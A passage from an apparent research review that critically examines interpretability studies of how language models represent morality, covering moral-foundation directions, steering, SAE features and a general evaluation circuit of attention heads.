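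The split of moral foundations into two groups is a prediction about which answers go together across people. The distance between two directions in one model measures something else, perhaps how similar the texts about two foundations are. Someone can value loyalty and sanctity equally and still tell betrayal from desecration. The split could therefore exist among people and be missing from a model's hidden states. Its absence there would be only weak evidence against the theory as psychology, but a good reason not to describe the model in terms of the two groups.

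The categories are disputed for people too. Psychologists usually test them by fitting a model in which a few underlying traits produce answers to a questionnaire. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) report that a five-trait model of the questionnaire's original data scored 0.824 on an index of fit, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual threshold. They reached a good fit with seven foundations, after separating purity from sanctity and loyalty to one's clan from loyalty to one's country. Their model still grouped the foundations into individualising and binding ones, and it was supported in five samples totalling 11,496 participants. But Wild and colleagues found only weak support for the two groups when they analysed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana to a revised questionnaire, though they found good support for six foundations.

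### Rival accounts of human morality

The theory of dyadic morality explains moral judgement by a single template. Schein and Gray (2017) argue in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* that people condemn an act to the extent that it breaks a norm, feels bad and seems harmful, where harm means that an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. The harm only has to be perceived, so someone who thinks that burning a flag wounds the nation sees a victim even if others do not. In an earlier version of the theory, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) accept that immoral acts are diverse, including murder, incest and disobedience, but argue that people match all of them to the same template.

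Much of the dispute is about purity. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* reviews papers from 1990 to 2019 and argues that psychologists have used the word for many different things, which have little in common except that they contrast with obvious harm to another person. It concludes that these concerns rest on culturally shaped perceptions of harm. Some experiments suggest otherwise. In *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, participants judged defiling oneself to be worse than harming oneself, but defiling others to be as wrong as harming them. A single scale of harm can explain the first result only if people think defiling oneself does more damage than injuring oneself.

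Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation has more categories than Moral Foundations Theory. *Less Is Moral* (2026) lists its seven kinds of cooperation as helping family, loyalty to a group, reciprocity, heroism, deference to superiors, fair division and respect for property. Group loyalty and deference correspond to the foundations of loyalty and authority, but family, heroism and property have no matching foundation. According to Zakharin and Bates, Curry and his co-authors also argue that the purity and care foundations include content that is not moral.

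In Moral Foundations Theory, the medicine case sets care against fairness and authority. The rival theories analyze it differently. In dyadic morality, the judgement depends on whether the judge sees the child or the pharmacist as the victim. In Curry's theory of morality as cooperation, the theft is a breach of property, and changing "a dying child" to "her dying child" adds a duty to family, which is a separate category. In Moral Foundations Theory, the main concern after that change is still care.

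### Directions for the five foundations

Yu and colleagues studied seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version. They derived a direction for each foundation by contrasting about 200 one-sentence scenarios with a similar number about breaches of social convention. They then tested the directions on a separate set of Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. Posts about care, for example, should lie further along the care direction than non-moral posts.

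In all 35 combinations of a base model and a moral foundation, posts about the foundation were separated in at least one layer. Later training increased the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that models acquire these distinctions by learning to predict text, and that instruction tuning only modifies them.

The separation is modest. One measure is the probability that a randomly chosen post about a foundation lies further along its direction than a randomly chosen non-moral post, where 0.5 is chance. Across the five foundations, the median for the base models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because each comes from the layer where it was largest among those where the posts differed as expected. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the difference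 was reversed in a third of the layers, on average across the foundations. So the models encode something about each foundation, but the directions detect it only weakly in ordinary writing.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions affect behaviour by steering the models while they answered a moral foundations questionnaire. The models rated statements from 1 to 5, and the score for a foundation was the average rating of its statements. In 68 of 70 model-foundation pairs, the score rose almost in proportion to the steering strength.

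This result is less impressive than it looks. For each combination, Yu and colleagues tried every layer and chose one where the response was positive and nearly linear. Small changes to a smooth function's input usually have nearly linear effects, and with dozens of layers to choose from, even a random direction would probably raise the score at one of them. Yu and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. They also don't report whether steering towards care changed the other four scores, which would have risen too if the direction simply made high ratings more likely.

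A further experiment gives better evidence that the effects are specific. Yu and colleagues steered models along a direction from authority to care and gave them a questionnaire about general values, correcting for any overall tendency to give high or low ratings. Psychologists would expect concern for others' welfare to rise and attachment to tradition and conformity to fall. Of 84 shifts, 64 had the expected sign. Chance would give about 42, although the shifts are not independent, since some scores are averages of others. Four models shifted as expected on every measure, while the base version of Mistral-7B did so on none. The theory also predicts that the models would rate their own politics as more liberal, but only four of the 14 did.

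### Features chosen to match the directions

Yu and colleagues also steered with SAE features. For each foundation they summed ten features, and in 17 of 20 cases the sum changed the questionnaire score more steeply than the foundation direction did. They take this as evidence that the foundations consist of smaller interpretable parts that affect behaviour, such as separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

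An SAE learns its features without moral labels, so one might think that these features confirm the five categories independently. They do not, because Yu and colleagues selected, at each layer, the ten features most similar to the foundation direction. A sum of vectors that each point slightly towards v points much more strongly towards v. Suppose each of the ten features has length one and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with v, and that they have nothing else in common. The cosine similarity of their sum with v is then

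10 × 0.2 / √(10 + 90 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.54.

The sum is therefore partly a reconstruction of the direction. The same procedure would find ten features for any direction, including one that separates scenarios set in schools from those set in hospitals. The sum often had a larger effect than the direction, but each intervention was tested at its own best layer.

The names of the features don't provide an independent test either. GPT-5.1 could assign each feature it described only to one of the five foundations or to none, so it couldn't report a feature for property or family. Many of the features it assigned to a foundation seem to track topics. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a feature for the word "assistant" in job titles counted as authority. In Qwen2.5-7B, a feature for descriptions of low-calorie food counted as care. GPT-5.1 found no feature in any of the models that it could confidently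 assign to loyalty, yet steering with the ten loyalty features raised the loyalty score in Llama. Yu and colleagues suggest that their sample of web documents was too small to reveal what those features respond to. If so, the names do little to explain the steering effect, at least for loyalty.

### How the foundations relate to one another

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied the angles between the directions for moral foundations in three OLMo base models. The study trained a linear probe for each of six foundations, including liberty, to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. Each foundation's direction is its probe's learned weights. Unrelated directions would have cosine similarities near zero. If all six were nearly the same, the model would be detecting only that a sentence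 is about morality.

In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine similarity of the moral directions was 0.26, which falls between these extremes. Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for properties such as tense, sentiment and grammaticality. Their average similarity was 0.013. The moral directions therefore share a component that the non-moral ones lack, though this component may reflect emotional or evaluative content in general.

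The measured similarity between concept directions depends heavily on the comparison sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with one common pool of neutral statements, the average similarity rose to 0.53, because all six directions then included the difference from the same pool. The main experiment avoided this by pairing each moral sentence with its own neutral counterpart. Yu and colleagues used one set of social conventions as the comparison for all their foundation directions, so some of the similarity among those directions may come from the conventions.

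Neither study found the individualising and binding groups. Reblitz-Richardson tested for them by comparing the theory's division of the six foundations with every other division into two groups of three. There are only ten such divisions, so even if the theory's had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The theory's division ranked no higher than fourth at any layer of OLMo-2 1B, which gives a p-value of 0.40 at best. This is no evidence for the groups, but the test could have missed a small effect.

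Yu and colleagues address this question in an appendix, where they use the Reddit posts to measure how far apart each pair of foundations is. The table shows their results alongside the cosine similarities that Reblitz-Richardson reports for the middle of OLMo-2 1B. A higher cosine similarity means that two foundations are closer, and the average is 0.26.

| Pair | Prediction from the two groups | Yu and colleagues, 14 models | Reblitz-Richardson |
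|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | Close | Close in all 14 | 0.33 |
| Care and fairness | Close | Further apart than fairness and authority in 12 | 0.26 |
| Fairness and authority | Far apart | Closer than fairness and care in 12 | 0.29 |
| Sanctity and loyalty | Close | Sanctity isolated in 12 | 0.24 |
| Sanctity and authority | Close | Sanctity isolated in 12 | 0.30 |

The studies agree on the first three rows even though they used different models, sentences and ways of finding directions. Fairness, loyalty and authority lie fairly close together, with care further away. The studies agree less well about sanctity. Most of the base models also show the overall pattern, so instruction tuning cannot be the main cause, although Yu and colleagues attribute it to training that rewards compliance. The content of the scenarios may matter more. Stories about fairness, loyalty and authority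 tend to take place in firms, teams and schools, where there are rules and superiors, while stories about care usually involve injuries and hurt feelings.

Reblitz-Richardson emphasises a different pattern, in which a clustering method put care and sanctity in the same group at 10 of 16 layers. The suggested explanation is that both concern protection, whether of people or of sacred things. This would fit dyadic morality, which regards purity as a matter of harm. However, care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair at all three layers for which Reblitz-Richardson gives full figures (0.20, 0.23 and 0.20, against averages of 0.22, 0.26 and 0.26). A clustering method that merges the closest groups first can put two directions together because neither fits well anywhere else. This explanation would also be more consistent with the finding by Yu and colleagues that sanctity is usually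 far from everything, including care.

### What a dilemma adds to its two foundations

Many moral problems set one foundation against another. Reblitz-Richardson collected 20 short dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. For each pair, a probe learned to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral texts. If the model represents a dilemma as a combination of its two foundations, the probe's direction should lie largely in the plane that contains the two foundation directions.

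Let w be the dilemma's direction and a and b the directions for care and authority, all of length one. Because a and b overlap, we cannot simply add up their squared similarities with w, which would count the overlap twice. We first remove from b the part that lies along a, and rescale what remains to length one:

b′ = (b − (a · b)a) / √(1 − (a · b)²)

The share of w that lies in the plane is then

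S = (w · a)² + (w · b′)².

S is 1 if w lies in the plane and 0 if w is perpendicular to it. Suppose a · b = 0.26, the average similarity between foundations, and w has a similarity of 0.27 with both a and b. Then w · b′ = (0.27 − 0.26 × 0.27)/0.966 = 0.207, and S = 0.073 + 0.043 = 0.116. This is close to the published average of 0.118, which is the basis for the statement that the two foundations explain about 12% of a dilemma's direction.

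The 12% seems low if a dilemma's direction is a combination of its two foundations' directions, but two random directions would explain only about 0.1%. Because all moral directions resemble one another somewhat, a better comparison is with pairs of foundations that the dilemma does not involve, which explained 4.4%. Both the 12% and the 4.4% come from the layer where each dilemma's own foundations explained the most, which exaggerates the gap. Averaged over all layers, the figures were 9.1% and 3.9%. The difference is statistically clear, and similar ones appeared in the two other models, so the direction for a dilemma about care and authority does contain something specific to those two foundations.

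In the paper's abstract, Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remaining 88% as structure specific to the conflict and concludes that the model "represents moral tension itself". At least two other interpretations are also possible.

Style accounts for some of the remainder. The dilemmas are short stories, whereas the foundation probes were trained on plain statements. When Reblitz-Richardson compared all the directions, the dilemmas formed one cluster and the foundations another. Keeping only the part of each direction that lies within the space spanned by the six foundation directions removed this separation, and sanctity, for instance, then grouped with dilemmas about sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the original separation to the style of the texts.

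Estimation error and differences between datasets probably account for much of the rest. Each dilemma probe was trained on only 16 pairs of texts to estimate a direction with 2,048 dimensions. In another experiment in the paper, Reblitz-Richardson estimated the foundation directions for OLMo-2 7B a second time, from five published scenarios per foundation, and compared them with the directions from the original sentences. The similarity between the two directions for the same foundation was between 0.07 and 0.21, so one direction explains less than 5% of the other (the similarity squared). Estimates from so few scenarios are noisy, but if two measurements of the same foundation overlap this little, we can infer almost nothing about tension from an unexplained 88%.

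To isolate the conflict, one could write stories in the same style as the dilemmas but with both foundations favouring the same act. In the nurse's case, the protocol might require the painkiller. If the directions for these stories left the same remainder as those for the dilemmas, the remainder would not be about conflict.

Reblitz-Richardson also found that the two foundations contribute about equally to the part of w that lies in their plane, and inferred that the model represents both claims before choosing between them. But the probe learned only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral texts, and nobody asked the model for a verdict. One would expect roughly equal contributions if each story mentions both topics.

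### From separable to organised

Yu and colleagues conclude that their results support pluralist theories of morality over theories based on harm alone. In outline, the argument is this:

1. Models have separate directions for the moral foundations.
2. If models represented morality as a single dimension of harm, the directions would coincide.
3. So models organise morality into several dimensions, as pluralists say people do.

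The first premise is only partly true, because the directions for loyalty and authority nearly coincide in all 14 models. But even if all five directions were clearly separate, the conclusion would not follow. Theft and incest are very different acts, as Gray and colleagues acknowledge, but according to dyadic morality people condemn both to the extent that they perceive an agent harming a victim. A model could likewise distinguish five kinds of story and still compute its verdicts from one signal about harm. Yu and colleagues are more careful in their appendix, where they warn against treating the distances between foundations as a direct test of Moral Foundations Theory and say it is unclear how their directions relate to dyadic morality.

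Separate directions are easy to find for almost any consistently labelled topics. Reblitz-Richardson's six moral probes and six non-moral probes all reached perfect accuracy. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues examined earlier claims that categories of concepts form neat geometric shapes inside models and that the levels of a concept hierarchy correspond to perpendicular directions. They found the same geometry almost everywhere they looked, including where it should not have appeared. An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, used made-up categories as a control, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". In a space with thousands of dimensions, a few arbitrary directions will nearly always be close to perpendicular.

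The angles between probes also don't reliably show how a model relates two concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that two different features can have almost identical probe directions, unless the lengths of the vectors involved are limited. Reblitz-Richardson partly addresses this worry by repeating the analysis with directions calculated by subtracting averages, and again the foundations did not form individualising and binding groups.

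The scenarios of Yu and colleagues make it particularly hard to say what the directions represent. To keep the foundations distinct, the instructions for generating scenarios about emotional harm ruled out authority roles and conflicts between groups, and told the language model to write about strangers instead of families or superiors. These restrictions are sensible for producing pure examples, but as a result a direction from authority to care might track whether the story includes a boss. One could check with two new sentences, "A manager mocks an employee" and "An employee ignores a manager's instruction". Both include a boss, but only the second describes a breach of authority, so a direction labelled "authority" is mislabelled if it responds equally to both.

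Testing a claim about how a model organises moral judgements requires comparing different ways of categorising the same scenarios. Researchers could label one set of scenarios by the five foundations, by Curry's seven kinds of cooperation, by who harms whom and how badly, and by setting, such as home, school or workplace. They would then build directions for each scheme in the same way and test them on scenarios from a different source. A scheme can fit better simply because it has more categories, so each would need a control with the same number of arbitrary but consistent topics.

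Neither of the two studies made such a comparison, and no published study appears to have done so inside a language model. Reblitz-Richardson chose Moral Foundations Theory for practical reasons, because it provides a manageable number of directions and a prediction to test. In the closest experiment to a comparison, Reblitz-Richardson grouped the hidden states of moral sentences without using labels. The groups hardly matched the foundations, with an agreement score of 0.03 at the best layer (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match), so the foundations are not the main way these hidden states differ. But the groups themselves were weak, so this doesn't show that another theory's categories would match them better.

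Even the best-fitting scheme might describe only what the model encodes, not how it reaches verdicts. Researchers could test the rival theories' different predictions about verdicts by changing one signal at a time. For dyadic morality, they would find the part of the hidden state that changes when a scenario gains an obvious victim, and swap it between scenarios about theft, betrayal and desecration. If this signal moved all the verdicts by about as much as adding a victim to the text does, while swapping the topic had little effect, harm would explain the verdicts and the foundations would only classify the stories. Pluralism would require different foundations to affect the verdict through different signals. Reblitz-Richardson took a first step by removing each foundation's direction from OLMo-2 7B, which disrupted the model's text about that foundation more than its text about the others.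 But the experiment didn't include a comparison with random directions, and it measured how well the model continued a text instead of what it judged to be wrong.

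## Whether models have specifically moral machinery

Describing a model's components in terms of consequentialism, deontology or Moral Foundations Theory assumes that those components deal specifically with morality, and they may not. The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" raises a moral question, but it also requires an evaluation of someone's conduct, as a sentence about bad manners or a risky shortcut would, and it ends in the word "morally". A component that changes the model's verdict could be responding to the moral content, to evaluation of any kind, or to that one word. If the component has just as much effect when the model calls a mural ugly, neither "duty" nor "care" is an accurate name for it.

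### The parallel dispute about people

Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgement. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel has argued since the 1970s that they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, his evidence came from a test in which children hear about a transgression and say whether it would still be wrong if the people in charge allowed it, or if it happened in another place or at another time. Children typically say that hitting someone would still be wrong, because it hurts, but that chewing gum in class is wrong only where there is a rule against it. Most children make this distinction by their fourth birthday. Turiel concluded that moral judgements, which concern harm, justice and rights, belong to a different domain from judgements about convention. *Young Children and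 Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* (2020) cites work in which three-year-olds also acted on the distinction, enforcing moral rules on everyone but conventional rules only on members of their own group.

Critics doubt that the pattern holds generally. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that Hindu participants in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar treated a widow's eating fish as a moral offence, although it does no obvious harm. Turiel and his co-authors replied that these participants did see harm in it, because they believed that fish would arouse the widow and lead her to offend her husband's spirit. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), Kelly, Stich and colleagues replaced playground offences with cases such as whipping and slavery, and participants' answers departed markedly from Turiel's pattern. Others have challenged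 the 2007 study's methods, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether the test identifies a psychological kind is an open question.

The main alternative is that people have one system for all kinds of norms. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, propose that this system has two innate mechanisms. One learns the norms of the surrounding community, and the other stores them and motivates people to comply with them and to punish violations. The stored norms would include rules about food and funerals as well as rules against killing. Sripada and Stich leave open whether moral norms are a distinct kind or a category that Western religion and philosophy have taught us to recognise. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris surveys work that has led many researchers to conclude that no specific cognitive process produces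 moral judgements.

Even a general norm system is fairly specialised. According to Heyes (2023), "norm psychologists" think the processes behind normative behaviour are specific to that domain and genetically inherited. An even more general mechanism would distinguish good from bad in norms, tastes and luck.

Researchers cannot decide between these views from answers alone. A child with a single mechanism for all norms could pass Turiel's test just by knowing which rules teachers can change. With a language model, researchers can also examine the components that produce the answers.

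### Pairs that separate morality from other standards

Liga and colleagues wrote minimal pairs of phrases in which one phrase is better than the other by some standard. The phrases in a moral pair differ in harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty.

| Kind of pair | Number | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
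| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

Five annotators rated 242 such pairs without knowing what kind each was meant to be. Liga and colleagues kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators agreed on which version was better and at least four agreed on whether the difference was moral, a matter of some other norm, or neither. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much the difference was a moral one, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

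The researchers gave every pair to 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each phrase appeared once followed by "is morally" and once followed only by "is". Two example sentences came first, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tyre bad, because models rarely continue a bare "is" with an evaluative word. The possible explanations of what an attention head responds to then predict different patterns:

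| What the head responds to | Prompts with "morally" | Prompts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content | Matters more for moral pairs | Matters more for moral pairs |
| Evaluation by any norm | Matters equally for moral pairs and other norms | Matters equally for moral pairs and other norms |
| The word "morally" | Matters equally for all pairs | Matters no more than a random head |

### Why raw effects mislead

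Liga and colleagues measured each head's effect on a pair by activation patching. With S as the score for approving words minus disapproving words, the effect of head h on pair i is

eᵢₕ = Sᵢ(worse version, with h's output from the better version) − Sᵢ(worse version).

They first looked for moral heads in an older set of 73 moral pairs ending in "is morally" and 32 descriptive controls with endings such as "is typically". In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs, so this test on its own would classify most of the model's heads as moral.

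But the average effect over all heads was 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs as on the controls, so almost any head would have passed. When Liga and colleagues instead compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", the ratio fell to 1.03. The larger effect must have come from the original controls' wording, answer words or descriptive content.

They therefore divided each effect by the total for its pair:

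shareᵢₕ = |eᵢₕ| / Σₖ |eᵢₖ|, where k runs over all heads.

Suppose a model has three heads, with effects of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 on a moral pair and 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005 on an etiquette pair. The first head's raw effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but it accounts for 60% of the total effect on both pairs, so it is not specially moral.

For the main test, Liga and colleagues took the ten heads in each model that differed most between the older moral pairs and controls. They added up these heads' shares on each new pair, then divided the average for moral pairs by the average for other norms. Choosing heads this way should push the ratio slightly above 1 even if none of them responds to moral content, because any two sets of prompts spread their effects over the heads a little differently, and these heads had large effects on moral prompts.

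### One circuit for many kinds of evaluation

The ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96), averaged over the 14 models. Liga and colleagues had decided in advance to treat anything between 0.8 and 1.25 as too small to make the heads specifically moral. The heads don't depend on the word "morally" either, as their share remains several times that of ten random heads without it:

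| Kind of pair | Multiple of the random share, with "morally" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Other norms | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Good or bad luck for a person | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Quality of a thing | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The third row comes from 58 more pairs, such as winning and losing a village raffle, which language models checked instead of the annotators. Nobody in these phrases does anything right or wrong, yet without the word "morally" the ten heads contribute as much to them as to breaches of etiquette. The heads are therefore more general than Sripada and Stich's norm system, which deals with rules. Liga and colleagues call them part of a general evaluation circuit, which is a more accurate description than "norm".

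Removing the heads also affected more than moral judgements. The preference for the better version typically shrank by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms with the word "morally", and by 18% and 21% without it. Removing ten random heads shrank it by about 1%.

Liga and colleagues also tested 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, half labelled acceptable and half unacceptable. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in average score between the two groups by 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1 to 3% for removing random heads. This shows that the heads matter for text the researchers did not write, but because all the scenarios are moral, it does not show whether the heads matter for other norms. The heads are an important part of the machinery but far from all of it, since the models still ranked most scenarios correctly without them.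 With one prompt, the chance that a random acceptable scenario outscored a random unacceptable one fell only from 0.90 to 0.86.

Liga and colleagues also searched for moral heads elsewhere by choosing, on half of the new pairs, the ten heads whose share on moral pairs most exceeded their share on other norms. On the remaining pairs, the ratio of the two shares was between 1.1 and 1.7 across models and prompts. But heads chosen to separate two kinds of non-moral norm from the other two had ratios of 0.9 to 1.7, so the moral heads were no more specialised. One result hints at a difference. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, 284 heads had significantly different shares on moral pairs and other norms when the prompt included "morally", while at most 7 differed between kinds of non-moral norm. The moral difference is spread across more heads in this model, though it is not larger in the heads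 that show it most.

Equal shares do not prove that a head performs the same computation on a theft and a rude remark, and Liga and colleagues say they cannot tell exactly what each head computes. But other measurements also suggest that the processing is similar. At the last token, the heads divide their attention among the parts of the prompt almost identically for moral pairs and other norms, and the preference forms at about the same layer for both.

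Steering experiments give the most direct evidence on whether models have specifically moral machinery. Liga and colleagues averaged the difference in hidden state between the better and worse versions of pairs about non-moral norms, then added this direction to the hidden state three-quarters of the way through the network. Adding it made the verdicts more favourable in all 14 models, for moral, non-moral and descriptive pairs alike. In other steering experiments, a direction labelled "care" or "utilitarian" could therefore change moral verdicts only because it overlaps with a general direction for approval. Researchers can check for this by adding the same direction while the model responds to prompts about table manners or raffles.

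The circuit may have more to do with putting evaluations into words than with making them. In one test, the models saw both versions of a pair as options A and B and chose a letter. Removing the ten heads typically weakened the preference by 24% on moral pairs and 21% on other norms. But it had a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets of heads in only 6 of the 14 models on moral pairs and 7 on other norms. In the rest, it is unclear whether the model needs these heads when it can answer with a letter instead of a word such as "good" or "wrong".

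### Features for the word "morally"

SAE features gave a different result. Liga and colleagues examined 14 SAE dictionaries from seven of the models and kept the features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. Each dictionary had between 37 and 222 of them. Since the moral prompts ended in "is morally" and most of the neutral ones in "is typically", the researchers swapped the endings in Llama-3.2-1B and measured the average activation of 91 such features:

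| Content of the phrase | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

These features mostly detect a word at the end of the prompt, and the content before it matters far less. A phrase about a harvest after steady rain activates them if it is followed by "is morally", whereas a phrase about a theft followed by "is typically" barely does. On the new pairs, the features were 70 to 99% as active for descriptive phrases as for moral ones when both ended in "morally". Compared with "morally", they responded about four-fifths as strongly to "ethically", half as strongly to "socially" and a third as strongly to "logically". When "Morally speaking" opened the sentence and "is" ended it, they were hardly more active than with no cue.

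Liga and colleagues compared moral pairs with other norms in identical wording and found features that respond more to content. Because any two groups of phrases will differ in something, they compared the number of these features with the number that separate some non-moral norms from others. The moral distinction had more features than any of the others in 12 of the 14 dictionaries when the prompt included "morally", but in only 3 when it didn't. The word seems to bring out a distinction that is otherwise one among several, though part of the effect may arise because "morally" suits the moral pairs best.

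These dictionaries are a poor instrument for the question. Let d be the difference between the hidden states for the two versions of a pair, and d̂ the same difference after the SAE has rewritten both states. The proportion of the difference that the SAE preserves is

R² = 1 − ‖d − d̂‖² / ‖d‖².

With "morally" in the prompt, the average R² was below zero in 13 of the 14 dictionaries, a worse score than assuming no difference between the versions would give. Without the word, the average was between 0.10 and 0.49. An SAE can reproduce each hidden state fairly well and still lose the small part that distinguishes comforting from mocking. The models could therefore have moral features that these dictionaries missed.

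### What the models know about the moral standard

Although the heads are general, the models can usually name the right standard when asked what a phrase "is a matter of" (in 81 to 92% of prompts). The same information is present when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Liga and colleagues tested eight models with up to 3 billion parameters on prompts ending in a bare "is". They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates what a model would say next from a hidden state midway through by replacing the remaining layers with a linear approximation. In 95 to 99% of comparisons at the best layer, the estimated probability of words such as "morality" was higher for a random moral pair than for a random pair about another norm.

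The lens also provides a direction for moral words. Removing or exchanging that direction at the last token weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. Preferences about other norms weakened by about half as much or not at all. Liga and colleagues cannot have tuned the direction to the test pairs, because it comes from the model's vocabulary.

This is the best evidence in the study that something specifically moral contributes to the verdicts. The effect is much smaller than the 18 to 23% from removing the ten heads at every token. However, when Liga and colleagues removed the heads at the last token only, the moral preference typically fell by 7%. At that position, the information about the standard may matter about as much as the ten heads do. The comparison is rough because the lens results cover only the smaller models.

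To separate the moral standard from the topic, Liga and colleagues wrote 23 sets of "twins", which differ only in who bears the consequences. For example, a driver sets off without fastening a child's seatbelt in one version and their own in the other. In 84% of the twins, the models gave moral words a higher probability for the version that endangers someone else. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, their verdicts also favored the better act more strongly when others were at risk. No combination showed the reverse.

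The researchers did not find the components behind this difference. In four Llama models, they had identified neurons whose removal weakened moral preferences by 5 to 9% and left other preferences nearly unchanged. But on the twins, removing these neurons weakened the preference in both versions about equally. The neurons seem to respond to the kind of situation, such as a dangerous car journey, rather than to the fact that someone else is at risk.

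In another experiment, Liga and colleagues tested recognising a moral matter separately from judging it. They computed a direction from other norms to moral matters and added it to the hidden state. This made all 14 models more likely to call something a moral matter, but when the models had to give a verdict instead, it lowered their evaluations of every kind of pair. So a direction can represent "moral" quite well and still affect verdicts in a way unrelated to moral content.

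All of these results come from short English phrases and fairly small open models, and the instruction-tuned models received raw text instead of a conversation. The pairs also exclude dilemmas, because at least four of the five annotators had to agree on the better version. For example, a person can prefer comforting a child to mocking one without weighing care against property. The medicine sentence does set standards against each other, so a model judging it might rely much more on information about which standards are involved. The pattern was similar from 1 to 14 billion parameters, but that is weak evidence about models many times larger.

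### Earlier evidence for moral components

Earlier studies mostly compared moral prompts with neutral ones. *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?* (Liga and Yu, 2025) instead looked for neurons that control moral verdicts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It used 284 pairs, such as lying to save lives and lying to save face, many of them paraphrases of one another. For each pair, Liga and Yu selected the neurons in two late layers whose activity at the last token differed most between the versions, then nudged that activity. Nudging five neurons per layer shifted the answer in the intended direction on every pair, and the opposite nudge reversed the shift. A larger intervention of the same type left the model's output unchanged on neutral prompts such as "The capital of France is".

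The ten neurons may control evaluation of every kind, not only moral stance. Prompts about the weather or geography involve no judgement of conduct, so general evaluation neurons would pass this test too. The criterion for success was also lenient. Liga and Yu first tested which way each neuron moved the answer and set the direction of the nudge accordingly, so almost any neuron with an effect would have pushed the right way. They counted a "flip" once the balance between approving and disapproving words had shifted by 0.039 in log-odds, which changes the odds by about 4% and need not reverse the verdict. They did not compare the chosen neurons with random ones, and list such placebo tests as future work.

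Liga and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison between moral and other norms in many more models. They measured how each neuron's activity changes when an act becomes unacceptable. In the late layers, the changes on moral pairs correlated at 0.70 to 0.94 with those on pairs about other norms. The neurons found in 2025 probably respond to evaluation in general rather than to morality specifically, though nobody has rerun that search with the new controls.

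Reblitz-Richardson found a component in all six moral-foundation directions, but this finding has the same problem, because sentiment was the only evaluative property among the non-moral ones used for comparison. Reblitz-Richardson describes a control that would settle the matter by using a matched set of emotional but non-moral concepts, but did not run it.

Liga and colleagues' results give some reason to expect such concepts to share the component. Their directions from worse to better acts for moral pairs had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94 with those for other norms. However, Reblitz-Richardson contrasted moral sentences with neutral ones, not good acts with bad ones, so the two kinds of direction may represent different things.

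### Where ethical terms could still apply

If the ten heads belong to a general evaluation circuit, ethical theory has little to describe at that stage. These heads contribute about equally to judgements of wrongdoing and of bad luck, and nearly as much to judgements about the taste of strawberries. No experiment has shown that the heads compare the outcomes of alternative acts, as a consequentialist procedure would.

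Ethical terms might instead describe the stages that feed the circuit. Liga and colleagues estimated the sources of the signals that reach the ten heads. Roughly a third arrive at the words that differ between the two versions, and most of the rest are split about evenly between the remainder of the phrase and the final "is" or "is morally". These proportions were nearly the same for moral pairs and other norms. Copying only the output of the first feed-forward block from the better version into the worse one recovered 70 to 80% of the preference, because that block carries the identity of the changed word. This makes sense if "mocking" is unfavourable in nearly any context, but then these phrases may contain no competing considerations.

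They might also apply later in the network. The ten heads directly contribute only about 2% of the difference between approving and disapproving words in the answer, so they must act mainly through later components. Without the word "morally", half of the preference has reached the last token about 53% of the way through the network, whereas the lens identifies the moral standard best at 60 to 90%. Perhaps these models evaluate first and classify the matter as moral afterwards. This order is uncertain because information can influence a verdict before the layer where it is easiest to read.

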